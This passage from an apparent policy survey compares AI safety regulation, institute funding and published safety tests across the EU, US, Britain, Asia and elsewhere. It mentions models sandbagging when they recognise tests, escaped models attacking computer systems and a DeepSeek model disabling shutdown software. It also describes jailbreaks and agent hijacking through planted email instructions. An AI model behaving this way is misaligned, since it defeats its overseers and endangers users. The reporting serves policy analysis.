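Better algorithms are one reason why capable models slip under a threshold. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. Another reason is that companies get more out of the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan's data, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), include two striking cases:

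- Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost identical after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on the pretraining measure, but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 only 137.

In May, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP, including GPT-4.5 but not o3. By those estimates, California's threshold covers GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model.

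Anthropic would rather pace development by testing how well finished models can evade monitoring and tracking how much AI contributes to developing the next model. Such tests come closer to what regulators care about than training computation does. But a developer can't run them until it has trained the model, and models sometimes recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Developers can estimate training computation before they start, so regulators can use it to decide which developers to question first.

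The EU's combination is therefore better than a threshold alone, because the Commission can designate a capable model that used little computation. It can also change the threshold, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. Both powers depend on the AI Office finding out about such a model in time. The open letter criticizes the most demanding duties for resting on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Kaplan's remark about public estimates supports this proposal, since it suggests outsiders have been getting the numbers wrong.

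### Does the Act change what companies do elsewhere?

A developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If it has to test whether the model can help people make weapons before selling it in Europe, American and Asian customers benefit from the same test. Stronger protection for the model's weights also benefits people outside Europe. Other measures can be regional, such as a filter that runs only on the European service.

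It is hard to tell how much the Act has changed what companies do. Several had safety frameworks before the Code existed and helped to write it. The Code also did not prevent the accidents of 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it a year earlier. Its clearest effect so far is that companies tell a public authority things they might otherwise keep to themselves.

Its influence on other laws is also easy to overstate, because the American texts resemble the European ones but were not necessarily based on them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, traces California's approach to a report commissioned by the state's governor, and describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's.

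In China, Zhang advises developers to prepare by building compliance into training and testing, through measures such as two layers of network isolation and monitoring of a model's written reasoning. This suggests that Chinese lawyers take the Act seriously, though it doesn't show that any Chinese company has followed the advice.

### Regulating other people's technology

Apart from Mistral, Europe has few companies near the frontier, so its rules mostly affect American companies. Critics can reasonably suspect that Europe is quicker to regulate when the burden falls on foreign companies.

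Governments routinely set safety rules for imported cars and medicines, and the case for doing so is stronger with AI because the harm can arrive without a sale. According to the open letter, escaped models attacked European computer systems this year. The Act also gives the same duties to every developer that sells a covered model in Europe, so none of them falls behind another by complying. The race argument is therefore weaker against a rule for a whole market than against one company's decision to slow down alone.

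A developer can avoid the rules by not offering its models in the EU and giving up the revenue. Meta showed in 2025 that this is possible by excluding individuals and companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 4 models. Withdrawal would deprive Europeans of a useful product and do little to protect them if the same model, running elsewhere, broke into their computers.

The objection is stronger on expertise. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies the EU wants to supervise, and most of those companies are in the United States. The AI Office can demand documents from companies in California, but it needs its own specialists to notice when something is missing.

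## How do Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and other states approach it?

Most states outside China, the United States and the EU have no binding rules written for frontier developers. Voluntary guidance is the norm in the Asia-Pacific region, except in China, South Korea and Vietnam, according to *Global AI Governance Frameworks* from the Hong Kong newsletter aisafetyhk.

| State | Main instrument | What it demands of frontier developers | Highest AI-specific fine |
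|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Voluntary testing by a public institute | Nothing | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk management for very large models | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Cooperation with government policy | None |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 | Nothing beyond existing law | None |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools | Nothing | None |
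| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Strategies and ethics principles | Nothing known | None known |
| Russia | Strategy and a voluntary code of ethics | Nothing known | None known |

### Britain: testing without a law

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and has a well-regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but no AI statute. Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, this doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If the institute found that a new model could plan an attack on a power grid, it could warn the company and ministers but couldn't stop the launch.

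The government once planned to change this. In January 2025 it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Almost two years later, it has no timetable for a bill.

Two parliamentary committees pressed for an AI bill in the autumn of 2026. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator with power to punish companies, a ban on some uses of AI and prior approval for some high-risk systems. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, with examples such as sexual deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners.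 A bill could adopt many of the report's recommendations and still do little about pathogens or loss of control.

The business committee's November report deals more directly with frontier safety. The ten gaps it lists include no legal power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting, no power to halt a deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also wants controls on how companies train and use models internally, since most of the 2026 incidents began there.

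Ministers have given several reasons for waiting to legislate. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer may train a model on data it has licensed, and one without licences mainly risks a lawsuit from the data's owners. Copyright law also doesn't address dangerous models trained in California and used in Britain.

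In September 2026 the UK government declined to support a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). That month the minister, Narayan, wrote to the business committee that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration (Narayan, 2026).

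### Britain: international principles first

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four: people stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI serves good ends. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also read out a letter from UK AISI, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

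Burnham hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he accepted governments might have to start on safeguards before then.

A reasonable argument for this order is that most frontier developers are outside British jurisdiction, and one set of rules would be easier for them to follow than twenty. But the EU has the same problem and deals with it by imposing duties on companies that sell in its market. Britain also has more reach than most countries without a frontier company of their own, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

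Waiting also weakens Britain's negotiating position, because Britain is asking other countries to accept independent checks and fast incident reports that its own law doesn't require. By 22 September Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration that called for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release (Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Norway co-sponsored the declaration, and more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

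The British government is passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would help after an incident like the summer's break-ins, but the bill puts duties mainly on likely victims, such as hospitals and power companies, rather than on the developer whose model attacked them.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content, "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending, and very large models. The developer of a very large model has to:

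- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life;
- set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
- report the results to the science ministry.

The law and its decree identify these models by their training computation, capability and effect on society together, with roughly 10^26 operations as the reference point (GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026)). That is as high as California's threshold, so it can miss strong models in the same way. The duties may apply to very few models, and perhaps to no Korean ones. The act does require large foreign providers to appoint a representative in Korea, whom the ministry can question.

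South Korea's penalties are small and slow. The government first orders a developer that neglects its safety duties to correct the problem, and fines it up to 30 million won only if it ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business held up this approach, with a first year of guidance before punishment, as an example for other countries. Amazon sells AI services, so its praise shows that the law is easy to comply with, but not that it improves safety.

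Korean lawyers and companies complain more that the rules are vague than that they are strict. In November, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee said it was unclear who had which duties, and that there was no adequate procedure for assigning blame or compensating victims when an AI system causes an accident by its own actions (ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026)). AI agents make such cases more likely.

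Later measures have mostly promoted AI. Under amendments in force since July, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy, according to the business daily Edaily. The national ethics principles of August have no legal force (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

### Japan and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with government policy and lets ministries investigate harm to people's rights and give advice, but it contains no fines. It relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the state. That may work well with a Japanese bank, but a developer in San Francisco has less to lose from a poor relationship with the Japanese government.

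In October 2025, Japanese ministers asked OpenAI not to let its video generator, Sora 2, copy Japanese characters. That request was about copyright, so it is poor evidence of how a company would respond if Japan asked it to hold back a dangerous model. Japan has had more influence through diplomacy. In 2023 it led the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

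India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on existing laws in areas such as data protection, online content and consumer rights. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI but do not require developers to test for it.

India is willing to impose binding rules on companies when it sees harm at home. Rules from February 2026 require platforms to label AI-generated content and remove some unlawful material within three hours of an order. If India can impose such a short deadline over deepfakes, it could also require frontier developers to report incidents, but it has chosen not to.

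### Singapore

Singapore has no frontier AI law either, and aisafetyhk groups it with Japan among Asia's lighter regulators. Its government developed AI Verify, a free toolkit for testing AI systems, and worked with the American standards agency to match the toolkit's tests to the American risk framework, so that a company can use one set of results in both countries. In January 2026 the government published one of the first government frameworks for AI agents. Singapore's safety institute has led joint tests with other countries' institutes, including some in languages other than English, where safeguards are often weaker.

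Singapore also brings rivals together. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. Few other places could have hosted both sides so easily. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. The document does not bind any government, but researchers can work on how to test a model or shut it down without settling who should win the AI race.

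### The Gulf states and Russia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia matter because of the computing capacity they buy. Abu Dhabi's planned AI campus would have a capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

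Those conditions are mainly meant to keep the chips and models away from China. They don't require anyone to test whether a model could help with weapons. The best evidence of frontier safety policy in the region comes from G42, whose safety framework calls for closer scrutiny as a model's capabilities cross set thresholds, according to GCSP. This is a company's promise, although G42 has close ties to the state. There is very little public evidence that either government checks such promises, or knows what its foreign customers train and run in these data centres.

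Even less is known about Russia. Companies such as Sber and Yandex build general-purpose models that lag well behind the frontier. Many Russian companies signed a voluntary code of ethics in 2021. President Putin has talked about AI mostly in terms of sovereignty, and in 2023 he warned against a Western monopoly. No public evidence shows that a Russian agency tests models for catastrophic risks. Such testing could be happening in secret, but Russia has given outsiders little reason for confidence.

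### The argument from access and development

Governments without frontier developers often worry more about being left without AI than about AI going wrong. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said, "Governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South." He added that computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest there. If a model can help a village clinic that has no doctor, delaying its use also leads to deaths, mostly in poor countries.

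The argument for countries to build their own AI became stronger in June 2026, when an American export control directive led Anthropic to take its strongest models offline. Washington regarded the directive as a security measure, but its allies saw it as a cut to their supply. A committee of British MPs concluded that even friendly countries could lose access to critical technology (MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026)). Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI policy official in South Korea, warned that such controls could return at any time and that Korea must keep building its own models (Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026)).

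If restrictions push more countries to build frontier models, they add competitors to the race, which usually raises the chance of disaster in the 2013 race model. Promising trusted foreign users reliable access might therefore improve safety more than the effort involved would suggest.

Access is also partly a safety matter. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a head start in repairing their software. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta that is left out of such a programme stays exposed for longer, and attackers may get a similar model before the hospital does.

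### Is this neglect?

A different ranking of risks explains the record of many of these states better than carelessness does. If a country has no frontier developer, foreign developers can ignore its laws requiring them to test their models. Its government can act on fraud, deepfakes and unemployment, so it is reasonable to assign its few officials to those problems.

But that excuse is only partly valid, because an engineered pathogen or self-spreading code would do the most damage where hospitals and cyber defences are weak, and some precautions are cheap. For example, a country can require large providers to report incidents that affect its people and can reuse another institute's test results.

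A government can also take catastrophic risk seriously without having a frontier developer. Australia, which has none, is preparing a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026). Norway and Finland have no frontier developer either. The charge of neglect fits best where a state has leverage and doesn't use it. Britain's leverage comes from its expertise and the leading laboratory in its capital, and the Gulf states' from data centres large enough to train or run powerful models. The charge is much weaker against a poor country that has none of these.

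### What these states can influence

A government with a large market has leverage over AI companies because it can deny them access. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, so OpenAI would hesitate to leave over a requirement to report incidents. A small country acting alone risks losing the product, but it could copy the EU's rules and ask for documents that companies already prepare for the EU.

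Several American allies also control parts of the chip supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory. These governments could make sales depend on safe use, but their economies rely on those exports, and the United States would resist limits on its own companies. It may be easier to set conditions on the use of data centres. A Gulf government could require anyone renting a very large cluster to state its purpose and provide a safety assessment, and the owner of the building could cut the power.

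Talent gives states less direct leverage, since researchers can move. But a country that pays skilled people to test models gains some influence with developers it would otherwise lack. Britain has offered to share its institute's expertise with other countries.

A country's vote matters most where the great powers need its agreement. Each national member has one vote in the International Organization for Standardization, which writes technical standards that can later become part of laws and contracts. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham's compact needs the support of India, Saudi Arabia and Russia as well as the United States and China.

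## How much money, staff and authority do governments give to AI safety?

Britain has the largest known budget for testing frontier models, but its institute can't order a company to do anything. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer hundreds of millions of euros, but it's unclear how many of its staff could test a model themselves. The United States, where the strongest developers are based, ran its testing centre on about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. China has several testing bodies, but none with clear authority over frontier risks.

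The table gives the latest known figures as of early December 2026.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Powers over developers | Access before release | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | £60 million for 2026/27, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 for an unstated period | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | None | Voluntary | Many |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026) | None | Voluntary, with five developers | Some; officials halted publication in June 2026 |
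| EU AI Office | Unknown | More than 125 in the whole office (2025) | Can demand documents and access, impose fines and order a withdrawal | Written reports from developers | None known |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unknown | About 30 (late 2025) | None | Unknown | Mostly guides and testing tools |
| CnAISDA (China) | Unknown | Unknown | None known | None known | None of its own |
| CAICT (China) | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown; companies register models for testing | Yes, mostly without naming the models |

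### Britain's institute

UK AISI had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain current operations, a cut even before inflation. A year later, after the summer's break-ins, the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over four years, this would raise the planned budget by half, to £90 million a year.

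The money seems to buy useful work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. However, companies choose what to publish, and CAISI may report some findings confidentially.

UK AISI also has influence that doesn't appear in its budget. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the prime minister would probably hear quickly about any alarming findings.

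### What the new names changed

Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025. In February of that year the British government changed the word to "Security" and said its institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. This made little difference to frontier safety, because the institute already worked mainly on severe risks. It still studies loss of control, which was the subject of its letter to the prime minister in November 2026.

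The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and focused it more on national security risks and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The 2027 budget request justifies CAISI's expansion partly by "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as quoted in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). CAISI is therefore expected both to find faults in American models and to help sell them. Its staff may do both honestly, but a foreign government has some reason to want another evaluation of the models.

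### What CAISI can afford

CAISI's $15 million for 2026 consisted of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that the staff, computing power and contracts CAISI would need for the tasks in the AI Action Plan would cost $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for a full one. IFP is campaigning for more funding, but Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the main bill on CAISI, has a slightly higher estimate of close to $100 million.

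The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, which would cover the minimal version. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI is one of the few parts of NIST that would grow. The agency's overall budget would fall by more than half, although much of that cut comes from one-off projects ending.

In June a House committee unanimously backed Obernolte's bill, which would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising that amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supports giving CAISI more resources, FedScoop reports.

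However, Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. It is funding agencies through a stopgap that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The federal loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so if Congress repeated last year's $10 million, CAISI would have less to spend than before.

### Who listens to CAISI?

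In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the new head of CAISI, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to his past work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In June, between those two departures, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Republican Senator Budd responded to the reports with a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the instruction as a pause while the government implemented the June executive order. CAISI and UK AISI still released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that summer, so the halt wasn't total. But the halt is hard to reconcile with the 2027 request, which includes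 $5 million for CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models.

CAISI also had little influence on the biggest decisions of the summer. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government's directive took the model offline, but Transformer found that the outcome depended on a struggle between senior officials, business leaders and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which power over the models belongs to people who lack expertise instead of those who understand them.

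The American government does more safety testing than CAISI's budget covers. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, according to Asia Society. A full count of government testing would include that work and the hacking tests under the June order, but neither has a published cost.

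### CnAISDA is a network

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its Chinese name more accurately describes it as a research network (研究网络). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions. These include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a state research institute. CnAISDA's listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua.

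When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA, it mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. They believed its leaders' claim to have government support but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. CnAISDA has no known power to demand a model from DeepSeek or delay a launch. If its experts found a serious danger, they would have to persuade a ministry to act.

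A network also suits the Chinese government, which can take part in international talks without choosing one institution as its safety authority or imposing new duties on developers. The members are well connected, though, and include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues thought a 2025 speech by Xi Jinping might already show the group's influence.

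### Who tests models in China?

Some members of the network test models themselves. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and its first edition included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT has anonymised most of its results. Customers therefore often can't tell which models to avoid, and outsiders can't check whether developers fixed the problems CAICT found.

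For the 2026 round, companies could register their models for tests in June and July and receive certificates. Registration seems to be voluntary. If so, a company can keep its riskiest model out of the tests.

Foreign observers can also miss public Chinese work. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding wrote that the benchmark's scope had shrunk, with one update covering only hallucinations (false statements by a model). He later withdrew the claim after finding CAICT's detailed tests of coding models in another report.

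The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) holds the real power over launches, but it isn't known how many of its officials could judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that frontier regulation in China depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Asia Society likewise found that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

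### The EU and Japan

The EU's AI Office has the powers that the other bodies lack. It has more than 125 staff, but only some of them supervise frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in business. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

In late 2025, Japan's institute had about 30 staff, and the government planned to double that number. The institute has no power over developers and mainly produces guides and tools that help companies test their own systems.

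### Safety spending and AI spending

Two governments, the British and the American, publish enough to roughly compare funding for AI safety with funding for AI development. The British figures below cover the four years to 2029/30 and exclude the extra £120 million. The American figures are budget requests for 2027.

| | Testing institute | Public AI research | Institute's budget relative to AI research |
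|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240 million | £1.6 billion from UKRI, the main public research funder | 15% |
| United States | $27 million | $655 million from the National Science Foundation | 4% |

The British research figure comes from the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Both research budgets may include some safety work, and both leave out other public spending on AI. In July the American government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). CAISI's 2026 budget is 0.3% of that. The comparison also leaves out the private money that pays for most frontier development. No comparable figures are available for China or the EU.

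The result also depends on what counts as safety spending. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in 2026, including at most $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Counting all of that money as safety spending could therefore give an American total more than five times as high as counting only CAISI's share.

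Britain's October package could be misread in the same way. It included £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence and the £120 million for UK AISI, so an official could claim £415 million for AI safety. Most of the biosecurity and cyber defence money would help Britain withstand an attack without making any model safer. The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in AI credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests. Ministers may find it slightly harder to confront companies that help supply one of their flagship projects.

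Adjusting for a country's size can mislead too, because a test of GPT-5.6 costs about the same whether a large or a small country pays for it. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's institute as a share of total government spending. The estimate of $84 million is a better guide because it is based on the work CAISI is supposed to do.

Money for outside researchers is harder to trace. Most countries spread public money for safety research across universities and general science programmes, and have no reliable national totals. UK AISI runs a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

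### Counting papers

Researchers can count published papers when budgets are secret, but the result depends largely on how they define a safety paper. A broad definition includes work on privacy, fairness and a model's resistance to errors, while a narrow one includes only work relevant to severe misuse or loss of control, such as tests of whether a model deceives its developers. Chinese papers are harder to count because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for it will also find ordinary cybersecurity research.

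In the best-known broad count of AI safety research, by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, safety made up about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022. American institutions led in safety research, even though China published more AI papers overall. This is modest evidence that China put less effort into safety in those years, but the data predate most of today's frontier models and are little guide to frontier safety in particular. No narrower count uses the same method for all the major countries.

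Paper counts also leave out work that companies don't publish, and they give every paper equal weight. Twenty papers that make small changes to a known attack may matter less than one test that leads a developer to delay a model.

### Does the funding match the stated concern?

Britain comes closest to matching its concern about AI with money, staff and authority. Its government warns about loss of control and pays for the strongest known public testing body, but hasn't given that body the authority its warnings seem to justify. The EU has matched its concern with legal power, but it's unclear whether it has also paid for enough expertise.

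The US AI Action Plan gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a central role, but the 2027 budget request would provide about a third of what the Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks that role would cost. The request is more consistent with Trump's speeches against regulation than with the plan.

China's leaders have spoken more seriously about the risk of losing control of AI since 2025, but there is no public evidence of matching funding. Universities and state laboratories may have such funding. China could make its concern much more credible by giving one of its testing bodies the right to examine frontier models before release and publishing the results with the models' names.

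## Are models from some countries less safe than others?

In most published tests, Chinese models have had weaker safeguards than the best American ones. But those American models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some other American developers do no better than the Chinese ones. The evidence also shows what companies publish more reliably than how carefully they work.

### Harmful requests and hijacked agents

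The widest known gap dates from September 2025, when CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Two of the tests dealt with safeguards:

- Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8%.
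- In agent hijacking, CAISI explains, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an assistant that is sorting someone's inbox may find an email telling it to send the owner's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey such instructions. In the simulation they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

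The second result is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the agents obeyed. If the American models obeyed 1% of the time, for example, DeepSeek's would have obeyed 12% of the time.

CAISI's next two evaluations, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, reported no jailbreaking or hijacking tests. It returned to safeguards in July 2026 with a model from Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a much more mixed picture:

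| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Hijacking with the best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to each model by an automated system | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less well than closed American ones |
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even under a jailbreak |
| 10 tasks of building an exploit (code that attacks a software flaw) | Never refused |
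| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2 therefore tends to refuse people who say they are criminals, and to help people who ask for the same kind of work without giving a reason. This is a serious weakness, though some of the unexplained requests will come from people who repair software for a living. GLM-5.2's hijacking result is much better than DeepSeek's in 2025, but a different company makes GLM-5.2, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek has improved.

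Chinese evidence also points to weak safeguards. In CAICT's 2025 tests of 15 Chinese coding models, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, according to Concordia AI. The models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time. CAICT has no obvious motive to make Chinese models look bad, but it tested no American models, so its results can't be used to compare the two countries.

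A Chinese safety group found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model has stronger safety controls than earlier versions but can still disable software meant to shut it down (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)).

### What CAISI compared with what

Every American model in CAISI's DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 tests came from OpenAI or Anthropic. CAISI tested none from Google, Meta or xAI, so its results don't show how Chinese models compare with American models in general.

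CAISI also tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions in July. It tested the American models with all their public safeguards, including classifiers, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no extra filters. The comparison is realistic, because a firm that hosts GLM-5.2 itself would probably use it that way. But it doesn't separate the effect of how Z.ai trained the model from the effect of how customers get it. CAISI notes that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results.

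The 2025 comparison was less lopsided in this respect because one of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. But a combined figure for the American group doesn't show how gpt-oss did alone.

Another limit of the biology test is that CAISI measured how often a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. A model that gave a detailed but useless recipe would score as badly as one that gave a working recipe.

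CAISI's motives are also open to question, because it is expected to help sell American AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Yet CAISI has also published findings that don't help American companies, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, in an evaluation whose tests it chose before seeing the results (CAISI, 2026). Its measurements deserve more trust than the press statements around them. Politicians can influence which models it tests and which results it publishes more easily than they can influence the measurements themselves.

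### A second opinion from Beijing

Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that covers 15 American and Chinese developers. The platform tracks the risks of hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first results, from the third quarter of 2025.

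Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score for each danger. In biology, the capability tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the safety tests include refusing harmful questions. It combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. If two models have the same capability score in biology, but one refuses nine in ten harmful questions and the other refuses three in ten, the second gets a higher risk index. A model that refuses nothing can still get a low index if its capability score is very low.

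OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices for all four dangers. The other families varied:

- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, all Chinese, rose early on and then fell for hacking, biology and chemistry.
- Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, rose steeply for biology.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control.

In a test with 31 jailbreaking methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, on a scale where higher means stronger safeguards. A fifth of the models scored below 60.

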